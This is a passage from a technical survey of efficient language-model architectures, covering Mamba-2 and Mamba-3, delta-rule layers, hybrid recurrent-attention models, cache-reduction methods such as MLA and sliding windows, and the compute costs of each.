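4. Add what each chunk inherits. The second chunk starts with 2, which decays to 1 and then 0.5, so its states become 3 + 1 = 4 and 3.5 + 0.5 = 4.

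Steps 1, 2 and 4 are matrix multiplications that the GPU can do for all chunks at once. Only step 3 is sequential, and with chunks of 128 tokens it takes 1/128 as many iterations as a scan over tokens.

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give the cost. For one head with state size N, head dimension P and chunks of c tokens, the forward pass over n tokens takes

2nc(N + P) + 4nNP + 2nNP/c

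FLOPs. The first term is the attention inside chunks, and the others are for computing, passing and reading the states. With N and P both at 128, the cost per token is:

| Chunk size | Inside chunks | Between chunks | Total FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,096 | 69,632 | 73,728 |
| 64 | 32,768 | 66,048 | 98,816 |
| 128 | 65,536 | 65,792 | 131,328 |
| 256 | 131,072 | 65,664 | 196,736 |
| One chunk of 8,192 | 4,194,304 | 0 | 4,194,304 |

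For a fixed chunk size, the number of FLOPs per token doesn't depend on the length of the text. Chunks of 8 would need the fewest FLOPs, but the matrices would be too small to use tensor cores well, and the kernel would have to handle a state of 16,384 numbers for every 1,024 input numbers. Chunks of 128 need 78% more FLOPs, but the state is then the same size as the chunk's input. As when FlashAttention recomputes its scores, the extra arithmetic takes less time than the data movement it avoids.

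### What Mamba-2 gained

With 64 state numbers per channel, the new algorithm ran 2 to 8 times as fast as Mamba's scan. It overtook FlashAttention-2 on sequences of about 2,000 tokens and was 6 times as fast at 16,000. Dao and Gu could make the state eight times as large as Mamba's with little slowdown. On a task that required the model to remember many key-value pairs, accuracy rose steadily as the state grew from 16 to 64 to 256.

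These speeds are for single layers. Dao and Gu warn that a complete Mamba-2 model might train less efficiently than a transformer at 2,000 tokens, because half of a transformer's layers are feed-forward networks, which run very efficiently. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) go further, writing in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* that SSMs and linear attention are generally slower than transformers in common pretraining conditions, with shorter contexts and larger, wider models. They were promoting their own convolutional layers, which they report have twice the throughput of SSM and linear-attention layers on an H100, but their claim agrees with Dao and Gu's warning.

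Some of the inefficiency was in the software, because Mamba-2's first implementation ran the algorithm as five separate kernels. In a later PyTorch blog post, engineers describe merging them into one, which made the module 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast on A100s and H100s by avoiding launch delays and unnecessary memory traffic.

Dao and Gu also supplied a comparison that was missing from the original Mamba paper, a Transformer++ trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile:

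| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 6.73 |
| Mamba | 2.8 billion | 6.22 |
| Transformer++ | 2.7 billion | 6.13 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.7 billion | 6.09 |

Transformer++ is slightly better than Mamba, so replacing attention doesn't explain Mamba's advantage over Pythia. Better training settings and other components were enough to produce it. Mamba-2 and Transformer++ both average 60.2% accuracy on seven downstream tests, so the compute-equivalent gain from switching to Mamba-2 is close to 1 at this size.

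### The delta rule

Decay frees capacity in the state, but it weakens every stored value. Suppose a text assigns the value 10 to key A, 20 to key B, and later 30 to A. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), the state before the last assignment is (10, 20). Linear attention adds the new value to the old one, so a query for A then returns 40 instead of 30. A decay of 0.5 halves the old value of A, but it also halves the value of B.

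The delta rule first reads what the state already holds under the new key, and then writes only the difference:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t(v_tᵀ − k_tᵀS_{t−1})

The layer computes β_t from the token to set how much of the difference to write. Keys have length 1. When β_t is 1, the layer reads 10 under A, computes a difference of 20 and adds all of it.

| Update | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
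| Correct answer | 30 | 20 |
| Linear attention | 40 | 20 |
| Decay of 0.5 | 35 | 10 |
| Delta rule | 30 | 20 |

The correction is perfect here because the keys are at right angles. With the overlapping keys from the first example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the delta rule returns the correct 20 for the second key, but 18.4 instead of 10 for the first. A state with N dimensions has room for only N keys at right angles to each other, so the delta rule makes better use of a limited memory without enlarging it.

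Lahoti and colleagues trace such layers to 2021 work by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber on "fast-weight programmers". The update is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value and the state's output for its key, so the layer in effect keeps learning as it processes the input.

The chunked algorithm needs an extra step for the delta rule because each token's correction depends on the corrections before it. Within a chunk, these dependencies form a triangular system of equations whose coefficients come from the β values and the dot products between keys. After the kernel solves this c × c system, the remaining work is again matrix multiplication. The layer therefore needs more FLOPs than Mamba-2 for the same dimensions and chunk size, but the total still grows linearly with n.

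### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention

The delta rule can replace one item but has no quick way to clear the state when the topic changes. Gated DeltaNet, introduced by Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh in December 2024, adds Mamba-2's decay factor:

S_t = α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The factor in brackets removes what the state holds under the current key, and α_t scales down the rest. An α_t of 1 gives the plain delta rule, and an α_t near 0 empties the state.

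Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, replaces the single α with a separate decay for each key dimension:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)Diag(α_t)S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

In the example, where each key has its own dimension, such a layer could let B fade while A stays at 30. This restores some of the control that Mamba-2 lost by using one decay per head. Both layers are now used in large models that also contain ordinary attention.

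Tests by Lahoti and colleagues show a mixed benefit from the delta rule. Gated DeltaNet had lower perplexity than Mamba-2 at two of four model sizes and was 0.01 to 0.02 higher at the other two. With 1.5 billion parameters, it found a fact hidden in 2,048 tokens of text 93.8% of the time on one test, compared with 53.8% for Mamba-2. On a harder version of the test, it scored 68.4%, compared with 87.4% for Mamba-2.

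### Three changes in Mamba-3

Mamba-3, from March 2026, goes back to the control-theory view of SSMs and changes Mamba-2 in three ways.

One change concerns how the layer turns a continuous equation into steps. Although the Mamba paper describes zero-order hold, the released code for Mamba and Mamba-2 used a simpler rule that adds only the current input, multiplied by Δ. Mamba-3's exponential-trapezoidal rule also uses the previous input:

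h_t = e^(ΔA)h_{t−1} + (1 − λ)Δe^(ΔA)B_{t−1}x_{t−1} + λΔB_t x_t

The layer computes a value λ between 0 and 1 from the token, and λ = 1 gives the old rule. The state now receives a mixture of two neighbouring inputs, so Mamba-3 can omit the short convolution that Mamba and most similar models apply before the recurrence.

This also depends on learned constants, or biases, that Mamba-3 adds to B and C, which seem to matter more than the new rule. In a 440-million-parameter model, going back to the old rule raised perplexity from 15.72 to 15.81, while removing the biases raised it to 16.49.

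Mamba-3 also has a complex-valued state. A real decay factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink the state, which makes it hard to track something that alternates, such as whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits is odd or even. A model can track this by rotating a vector 180 degrees at each 1 and checking its final direction. Mamba-3 groups its state numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle computed from the token. Rotating B and C by the accumulated angles instead gives the same output, much as many transformers rotate queries and keys to encode position, so the chunked algorithm still works.

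On the odd-or-even task, Mamba-3 scored 100% and Mamba-2 0.9%, on a scale where 0 is random guessing. On arithmetic with brackets, they scored 87.8% and 0.9%. A variant of Gated DeltaNet that can flip the sign of stored values scored 100% and 93.5% on the two tasks. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had found complex numbers unhelpful for ordinary language modelling, so the benefit may be limited to tasks like these.

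The remaining change, a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) form, is aimed at decode. To generate a token, an SSM layer must load its whole state but performs only about 2.5 FLOPs per byte moved, far below the H100's threshold of nearly 300. With MIMO, each head writes R inputs to the state at every step instead of one, and reads R outputs. With R at 4, a state size of 128 and a head dimension of 64, the paper's formulas give about 3.4 times the FLOPs for only 11% more memory traffic. This raises the intensity to about 7 FLOPs per byte, still low enough that the extra arithmetic can run while the chip loads data.

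Training has no such idle time to fill. Within a chunk, each of the R inputs interacts with each of the R outputs, which would multiply the work by R². Making the chunks R times shorter limits the increase to a factor of R. In practice, the MIMO kernels with R = 4 took twice as long as the single-input version.

### Mamba-3's quality and latency

Lahoti and colleagues trained all models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with a context of 2,048 tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven tests.

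| Model | Perplexity, 180 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.5 billion | Accuracy, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.89 | 10.51 | 55.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 16.76 | 10.47 | 55.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.52 | 10.45 | 55.8% |
| Mamba-3, single-input | 16.59 | 10.35 | 56.4% |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 16.46 | 10.24 | 57.6% |

The MIMO model has the lowest perplexity at every size, including the two not shown. Its feed-forward layers are slightly smaller than the other models', which keeps the parameter counts equal. However, even the largest model took only about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train, less than 1/3,000 of Beam's pretraining compute.

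At 440 million parameters, Mamba-3 also matched Mamba-2's perplexity with half the state size, which halves the data the chip must read for each new token.

For latency, Lahoti and colleagues compared their 1.5-billion-parameter models with Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller transformer, running on vLLM. One H100 processed 128 prompts at once and then generated as many tokens as each prompt contained. Times are in seconds:

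| Model | 2,048 tokens, prefill | 2,048 tokens, prefill and decode | 16,384 tokens, prefill | 16,384 tokens, prefill and decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.1 | 20.4 | 12.2 | 976.5 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.0 | 18.6 | 16.2 | 149.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.0 | 18.2 | 16.2 | 145.9 |
| Mamba-3, single-input | 2.0 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 140.6 |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 2.4 | 19.0 | 19.4 | 151.8 |

At 2,048 tokens, Mamba-3 is only 1.2 times as fast as the transformer. Mamba was four to five times as fast in Gu and Dao's test, but the baseline there was weaker and Mamba could serve more sequences at once. At 16,384 tokens, Mamba-3 is about seven times as fast, though the transformer's time is an estimate. Its cache for 128 sequences didn't fit in memory, so Lahoti and colleagues timed 16 sequences and multiplied by 8. The transformer processes prompts faster than Mamba-3 at every length they tested.

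The differences among the recurrent models are small and partly due to software, since Mamba-3 used newly written decode kernels and the other models used kernels already released. A single decode step with 16-bit numbers and a state size of 128 took 0.156 milliseconds for Mamba-3, 0.179 for its MIMO form and 0.203 for Mamba-2. The paper's text says that single-input Mamba-3 was the fastest in every configuration, but in its table Mamba-2 was faster with 32-bit numbers and a state size of 64, at 0.295 milliseconds against 0.310.

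### FLOPs, utilisation and quality per unit of state

The changes since 2020 save different things:

| Change | FLOPs | Hardware utilisation | Quality for a given state size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering in linear attention | Grow with n instead of n² | Depends on the kernel | Baseline |
| Chunks and one decay per head (Mamba-2) | More than a plain recurrence | Much higher in training | Slightly less expressive, but larger states become affordable |
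| Delta rule | More than Mamba-2 | Needs an extra step in each chunk | Better at replacing stored items |
| Trapezoidal rule and biases (Mamba-3) | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Lower perplexity |
| Complex-valued state (Mamba-3) | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Can track alternating states |
| MIMO (Mamba-3) | Up to R times as many | Higher in decode | Lower perplexity |

Only the reordering reduces FLOPs, and it reduces them very little at the context lengths used in these experiments. In a model as wide as the 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3, causal attention over 2,048 tokens takes about 8.4 million FLOPs per token in each layer, and multiplying by parameters takes about 100 million. By the chunk formula, single-input Mamba-3 with chunks of 64 replaces the 8.4 million with roughly 3.7 million, which lowers the total by about 4%. The MIMO form takes nearly 15 million, which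 makes the total about 6% higher than the transformer's. Any compute-equivalent gain from MIMO at 2,048 tokens must therefore come from its lower perplexity, and that gain must outweigh the extra FLOPs.

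## 2023 to 2026: limits of a fixed-size state and the turn to hybrids

By 2024 recurrent layers predicted text about as well as attention on average, but they still did badly at repeating exactly something from earlier in the text, such as a phone number. Most developers who put them into large language models have therefore kept some attention layers, so these hybrids save less memory than a pure SSM would.

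### A counting argument

Suppose a model reads a string of tokens and must then repeat it. A recurrent model has only its state to go on, so if two strings leave it in the same state, it gives the same answer for both and gets at least one wrong. A state of b bits can take 2^b different values, while there are vⁿ strings of n tokens from a vocabulary of v. The model can therefore copy every string only if

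n ≤ b / log₂v

A state of 8 bits has 256 possible values. With an alphabet of four letters, there are 256 strings of length four, so each can have its own state. There are 1,024 strings of length five, so the model can copy at most a quarter of them, and it can copy at most a sixteenth of the 4,096 strings of length six.

A transformer does not have this limit because its KV cache grows with every token. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved both results in *Repeat After Me*. Their two-layer transformer takes the last few tokens it has produced, finds where they occurred in the input, and outputs the token that came next. It can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size, if short sequences of tokens rarely repeat within them.

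For real models the bound is very loose. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model has 56 layers with 8,192 channels each and 128 state numbers per channel. At 16 bits per number, its state holds 940 million bits. Copying 500 tokens from its 256,000-token vocabulary takes at most 9,000 bits, about 1/100,000 of the state, yet in tests the model started to fail at about 500 tokens. The argument proves that every fixed-size state fails on long enough inputs, but it doesn't explain why SSMs fail so early.

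### Recall and copying in practice

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much poor recall matters for ordinary text. Differences in recalling information already mentioned in the text accounted for 82% of the perplexity gap between attention and gated convolutions, a family that includes H3. An attention model with 70 million parameters was better at this recall than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

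H3 had almost solved the older associative-recall test, which has only one query, so Arora and colleagues introduced a harder one with several. A model might read "A 1 C 3 B 0 M 8 G 5 E 4" and have to give the values for B and G. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used this test to evaluate Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), along with tests of reversing a random string and tracking 64 separate stacks. In two-layer models and on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, KDA was the most accurate recurrent layer on all three tests, and Mamba-2 failed all of them. Such models are trained only on the test, so the result shows what a layer can learn, which may differ from what it learns when trained on text. In Lahoti and colleagues' language models, Mamba-2 did better than Gated DeltaNet on one of two retrieval tests.

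Jelassi and colleagues also tested pretrained language models. A transformer with 410 million parameters outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding a person's phone number in a list of names and numbers, once the list was long enough.

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) repeated the phone-book test with 8-billion-parameter models they had trained on the same data. The transformer was almost always right up to 4,096 tokens, its training context length. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes after about 500 tokens, and training Mamba-2 on more than three times as much data didn't help. Their wrong answers often had several digits in the right places, so the state held an imprecise copy of the number, as expected when stored keys overlap.

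Accuracy improved when Waleffe and colleagues gave the name before the phone book instead of after it, but still dropped well before 4,096 tokens. The failure is therefore only partly due to the model processing the phone book without being told in advance what to keep.

Ku and colleagues point out that fixed-state layers save much only on very long sequences, where they also fall furthest behind attention in quality. This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace attention altogether.

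### NVIDIA's controlled comparison

Earlier comparisons of large hybrids with transformers usually changed the training data along with the architecture. Waleffe and colleagues kept the data, tokenizer and training settings the same. They trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2 model on 1.1 trillion tokens, then a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion.

The hybrid's mix of layers came from small experiments. In models with 130 million parameters, loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention, and the same was true at 840 million. The final model has 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 feed-forward layers. Only the attention and Mamba-2 layers move information between tokens, and there are six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer.

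MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and guessing would yield a score of 25%. The scores below come from prompts that included five solved examples.

| Model | MMLU after 1.1 trillion tokens | MMLU after 3.5 trillion | Average of 12 tasks after 3.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 46.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 29.2 | 48.7 | 54.7 |
| Hybrid | – | 53.6 | 55.8 |

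The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 tasks. Pure Mamba-2 also had a higher average than the transformer, despite its poor recall.

Mamba-2's low MMLU score after 1.1 trillion tokens seems to be mostly due to the question format. When Waleffe and colleagues left out the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, Mamba-2 scored 38.2 and the transformer 39.2. They suggest that SSMs contain the knowledge needed to answer but have trouble connecting an answer with its letter, which again requires moving information exactly from one place to another.

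The hybrid got its better scores with about the same compute. At a width and context of 4,096, attention adds about 8% to the transformer's FLOPs, so keeping only 4 of 32 attention layers can save at most 7%, and Mamba-2's arithmetic offsets some of that saving. MFU on 1,024 H100s was also similar, at 29.9% for the hybrid and 30.7% for the transformer. The hybrid trailed the transformer on MMLU at first and caught up only after 1.5 trillion tokens. A compute-equivalent gain based on MMLU would therefore have been below 1 for the first 40% of the run and above 1 for the rest.

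Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate tokens up to 8 times as fast as the transformer on long inputs, but they didn't measure this. The choice of baseline also favored the hybrid. The transformer has 32 attention layers with 32 KV heads each, and the hybrid has 4 with 8 each, so the hybrid's cache is 32 times smaller. A factor of 8 comes from having fewer attention layers, and the other factor of 4 comes from having fewer KV heads per layer, which a transformer could have too.

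A few attention layers were enough to fix the phone-book problem. A version of the hybrid extended to a 128K-token context looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of over 150K tokens. On 23 other long-context tasks, versions extended to 16K and 32K matched or slightly beat the transformer on average, though they had trouble with three tests that require combining several documents.

### Hybrids in large models

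AI21 Labs had already released a large hybrid, Jamba, in March 2024, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. MiniMax, a Chinese company, used the same ratio in January 2025 for MiniMax-01, which has 456 billion parameters and uses a form of linear attention instead of Mamba. NVIDIA followed its study with the Nemotron-H models and later Nemotron 3. Alibaba combined Gated DeltaNet with attention in Qwen3-Next.

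Moonshot AI first used KDA in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model, and then in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026. According to SGLang, an open-source serving project, K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, and 69 of its 93 layers are KDA layers. The other 24 use full attention and, according to SemiAnalysis, are every fourth layer plus the last one.

The cache reduction in the table is the number of attention layers in an all-attention model of the same depth, divided by the number in the hybrid.

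| Model | Recurrent : attention layers | Longest context | Cache reduction | Reported speedup | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 8B hybrid (2024) | 24 : 4 | 128K | 7× | up to 8× in decode (predicted) | NVIDIA |
| Jamba (2024) | 7 : 1 | 256K | 8× | 3× Mixtral on long inputs | AI21 Labs |
| MiniMax-01 (2025) | 70 : 10 | 4M | 8× | – | – |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 36 : 12 | 256K | 4× | over 10× Qwen3-32B beyond 32K tokens | Alibaba |
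| Kimi Linear (2025) | 20 : 7 | 1M | 3.9× | 2.2× in decode at 1M tokens, one sequence | Moonshot AI |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | 23 : 6 | 1M | 4.8× | 3.3× Qwen3-30B-A3B | NVIDIA |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 69 : 24 | 1M | 3.9× | – | – |

The developers reported all the speedups, and only the figures for NVIDIA's 8B hybrid and Kimi Linear compare otherwise similar models. Qwen3-Next uses about 3 billion parameters per token while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion, so much of Qwen3-Next's tenfold speedup comes from using fewer parameters, not from changes to attention.

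Kimi Linear's decoding speedup depends on how many sequences are processed at once. Its abstract claims up to 6 times the throughput of full attention at a context of a million tokens, but the measured speedup with one sequence at a time was 2.2. A quarter of the layers still have a cache, so the chip reads at least a quarter as much cache as with full attention for the same number of sequences. The report's figure of 6.3 also assumes that the smaller cache leaves room for more sequences, and the report calls this figure theoretical. Prefill was 2.9 times as fast at a million tokens and no faster at 4,000 to 16,000.

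Newer hybrids tend to have more attention, not less. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which predicted that frontier models would keep a minority of full-attention layers, gives about a quarter as the most common share in 2026, twice that of Jamba and MiniMax-01. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with three KDA layers per attention layer. Zhang and colleagues tested several ratios with the same FLOP budget, in models with about 650 million active parameters:

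| KDA : attention layers | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| All attention | 5.77 |
| 1 : 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 : 1 | 5.65 |
| 7 : 1 | 5.70 |
| 15 : 1 | 5.82 |

Lowering the ratio of fixed-state layers to full-attention layers from 7:1 to 3:1 reduces perplexity by less than 1% and doubles the cache, from an eighth to a quarter of what a model with only full-attention layers needs.

### MiniMax returns to full attention

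In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, a model with full attention in every layer. The company had already trained one of the largest hybrids in the world, so its choice of full attention was serious evidence against hybrids.

MiniMax gave two main reasons. The first was that its larger hybrids were clearly worse than full attention at multi-step reasoning, although its hybrids had looked as good on standard tests such as MMLU and MATH. Finding such weaknesses takes expensive experiments, because they don't show up in small models or on easy benchmarks.

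The second was infrastructure. Linear attention moves a lot of data for the arithmetic it does, so without more work on kernels, its lower FLOP count doesn't make it cheaper to run. MiniMax also listed three serving techniques that didn't yet work well with linear attention. One was prefix caching, in which a server keeps the results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. With a KV cache, the server can cut the cache off where the two prompts diverge. A recurrent state mixes everything read so far, so the server can only return to points where it saved a copy. Another was storing the state in low precision, which can make errors build up. The third was speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one must be able to undo the wrong ones.

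Moonshot published Kimi Linear a few days later and claimed it was the first hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons. Its linear layers are stronger than MiniMax-01's, which had a fixed decay and no delta rule. After 1.4 trillion tokens of training, Kimi Linear scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 47.2 for an otherwise identical full-attention model. It also improved faster during reinforcement learning on maths problems. The report's tables contradict the abstract's claim that Kimi Linear won on all tasks by a sizeable margin. The two models tied on the MATH benchmark, and full attention was ahead on three of the eight long-context scores and, after fine-tuning, on two of the twelve short-context ones.

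The same tables partly support MiniMax. Moonshot also trained a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, which beat full attention on most of the short tests. Those tests did not reveal that it did worse on the long-context ones, where it averaged 51.2, against 52.2 for full attention and 54.5 for Kimi Linear.

Moonshot responded to the infrastructure problem by building what was missing. Kimi (2026), the company's model team, concedes in *Kimi K3* that KDA "poses new challenges for conventional prefix caching" and says it contributed an implementation to vLLM. It reports that over 90% of input tokens in coding work hit the cache on its own service, where cached input tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached ones. MiniMax's practical objections therefore look like engineering problems that a large developer can solve, but its worry about multi-step reasoning is harder to settle from published benchmarks.

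### Do hybrids need less training compute?

How much a hybrid adds to effective compute depends on whether it reaches the same loss with fewer FLOPs and whether that advantage grows with model size.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained five full-attention models with 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, then trained hybrids with the same settings, all at a context of 4,096 tokens. With compute C in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs (a day at 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second), the fitted losses are:

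- full attention: 2.3092 × C^(−0.0536)
- Kimi Linear: 2.2879 × C^(−0.0527)

They summarise the difference as a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16. Setting the two losses equal shows how the gain depends on scale:

gain ≈ 1.19 × C^(−0.017)

That gives 1.18 for the smallest model and 1.14 for the largest. Extended to Beam's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, it gives 1.00, or no gain. That last number is unreliable, because Beam's compute is about 2,500 times that of the largest of these runs, and a tiny error in either exponent would change the answer. Still, the curves show no sign that the gain grows with scale. They may slightly understate Kimi Linear's gain, since Moonshot tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid.

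The meaning of the 1.16 depends on how one counts FLOPs. By the report's formulas, with heads of dimension 128, full attention at 4,096 tokens takes about 1.05 million FLOPs per token per head, and KDA takes about 127,000. The two are equal at about 500 tokens. Since a quarter of the hybrid's layers still use full attention, the full-attention versions of these five models need roughly 11% to 13% more FLOPs per token than the hybrids. If C includes attention's arithmetic, most of the gain comes from saving arithmetic, and learning more per token adds only about 4%. If C is 6ND, the whole 1.16 comes from learning more per token, and the gain would be about 1.3 if attention's arithmetic were also counted.

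Hybrids save a larger share of FLOPs as context length grows. At 131,072 tokens, the largest full-attention model would need about 2.7 times as many FLOPs per token as its hybrid counterpart. At a fixed context length, the share saved shrinks as models get wider. A forecaster who applied one multiplier to all models would miss both effects.

Other comparisons are harder to convert into a gain:

- MiniMax's scaling experiments for MiniMax-01, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, also found lower loss for hybrids than for full attention at the same compute. Its later experience with M2 is a reminder that lower loss doesn't guarantee better reasoning.
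- In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered loss by about 0.02. On Moonshot's curve for full attention, going from a loss of 2.00 to 1.98 takes about 20% more compute. The comparison is between two recurrent layers, so it doesn't show how far either is ahead of full attention.
- *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compared several recurrent layers in models with 350 million parameters. A KDA hybrid had the lowest loss, but the fastest model to train was a pure Gated DeltaNet, and the two used different optimisers.
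- Ku and colleagues' hybrid of convolutions and attention, StripedHyena 2, had a perplexity of 2.83 at 7 billion parameters, compared with 3.09 for a transformer. It also trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as their optimised transformer at 7 and 40 billion parameters. However, the perplexities are for DNA, where exact recall may matter less than in text.

On long sequences, StripedHyena 2 trained faster than the transformer because it needed fewer FLOPs, even though its MFU was lower. Ranking the two architectures by MFU alone would therefore put the slower one first.

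Kimi K3 is the largest hybrid with published details, but it is weak evidence of how much hybrids contribute. Kimi reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2, a full-attention model. That figure combines the effects of KDA, new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training methods. If KDA contributed the factor of 1.16 measured on small models, the other changes would account for a factor of about 2.2.

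Kimi says K3 is still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the layer designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these models are hybrids or how much of their progress comes from changes to attention.

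## 2019 to 2026: smaller caches and sparse attention

Hybrid models save memory by replacing most of their attention layers. The alternative is to keep attention and make it more efficient, either by storing fewer numbers per token or by reading only some of the stored tokens. Both methods save time in decode. Storing less also saves memory, but reading less can leave the cache as large as before. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi and Moonshot all use at least one of these methods in their large 2026 models.

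### Multi-query and grouped-query attention

In standard multi-head attention, each query head has its own keys and values. A model with 80 layers and 64 query heads of dimension 128 therefore stores 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, the cache for 131,072 tokens takes up 320 GiB, more than four H100s can hold.

In 2019 Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all query heads share one set of keys and values. That reduces the cache to 5 GiB. Grouped-query attention (GQA), from 2023, is a compromise in which each group of query heads shares one set. With 8 KV heads, each group has eight query heads, and the cache takes up 40 GiB. According to Singh, multi-query attention is slightly worse than multi-head attention at the same model size, and the loss of quality from grouping is minor.

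Neither method reduces attention's FLOPs, because all 64 query heads still compute a score for every token. Both raise the arithmetic intensity of decode, from 1 FLOP per byte to 8 with grouping and 64 with a single KV head. All three values are far below the H100's threshold of nearly 300, so attention time during decode falls almost in proportion to cache size.

### Multi-head latent attention

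Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short vector, called a latent, for each token. Each head uses its own learned matrices to compute keys and values from the latent. The latent usually has 576 numbers, 64 of which encode position. In the 80-layer example, this makes the cache 11.3 GiB.

Expanding every latent for each new token would take too much computation, but the model can apply the matrix to the query instead. Suppose a token's latent c is (2, 1), and a head computes its key as Wc, where W has the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The key is then (2, 3, 2), and a query q of (1, 1, 0) gives a score of 5. Multiplying the query by the transpose of W gives (2, 1), whose dot product with the latent is also 5. The same reordering works for the values, so all heads can read the same latents during decode, as in multi-query attention. The model usually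 still expands the latents in training and prefill.

The drawback is that each dot product in decode runs over 576 numbers instead of 128. MLA needs about four times as many FLOPs per head for scores and values combined, which is acceptable on a chip that would otherwise sit idle during memory reads. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, points out that DeepSeek chose the number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800, which makes it a poor fit for other hardware. Zhipu therefore removed a third of the heads and made the rest larger, which reduced the arithmetic in decode without changing the amount in training.

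MLA's quality also depended on the training method. In Zhipu's tests with the Muon optimiser, GQA with 8 KV heads scored 38.5 on the coding test HumanEval, compared with 33.5 for MLA. Applying Muon to each head's matrices separately raised MLA's score to 36.7. Zhipu says MLA then matched GQA, though GQA still led by 1.5 to 2.6 points on three tests.

### Sliding windows

In a sliding-window attention layer, each token attends only to the last w tokens. The layer's cache stops growing once the text is longer than w, and its arithmetic grows in proportion to the text length n. With a window of 128 tokens and a context of 131,072, the layer stores 1/1,024 as much as a full-attention layer. Developers usually keep some full-attention ("global") layers so that the model can still use information from anywhere in the text.

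Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 39 window layers and 9 global ones, and claims a nearly sixfold reduction in cache and attention arithmetic on long texts. The layer counts imply a reduction of about 5.3 times (48 ÷ 9).

Small windows cause a problem because softmax weights must add up to 1 even if nothing in the window is relevant. Xiaomi adds a learned "sink" term to the denominator, which absorbs some of the weight. If two tokens both have a score of 0, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. With a sink score of 2, each gets 1/(1 + 1 + e²) ≈ 0.11, so they contribute little to the layer's output.

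To test the design, Xiaomi trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens and then extended the context to 32,768 tokens. The RULER and MRCR benchmarks test whether a model can find and use details in long inputs.

| Attention | MMLU | RULER at 32K | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All global | 57.3 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| 128-token windows, no sink | 54.9 | – | – |
| 128-token windows with sink | 58.3 | 89.4 | 34.4 |
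| 512-token windows with sink | 58.3 | 84.7 | 19.6 |

The larger window did worse on long texts. Xiaomi suggests that a very small window forces the layers into clearly separate roles, with the global layers handling everything distant, but warns that the finding may be specific to its setup.

Windows work much worse in a model that has already learned to use full attention. Zhipu replaced full attention with a 4,096-token window in every other layer of a trained 9-billion-parameter model. Without further training, the model's RULER score at 128K tokens fell from 75.3 to 6.5. When Zhipu chose the layers by search instead, the score fell only to 54.0.

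### Native Sparse Attention

A sliding window chooses tokens by position, so it drops a phone number from the start of the text as readily as filler. Learned sparse attention chooses them by content. DeepSeek researchers proposed one version, Native Sparse Attention, in early 2025 and trained it into a model from the start. For each query it combines three kinds of attention:

1. Attention to summaries, each of which compresses 32 tokens into one entry. A new summary starts every 16 tokens.
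2. Attention to the tokens in the 16 most relevant blocks of 64, which the model chooses using the scores from the summaries.
3. Attention to a sliding window of 512 tokens.

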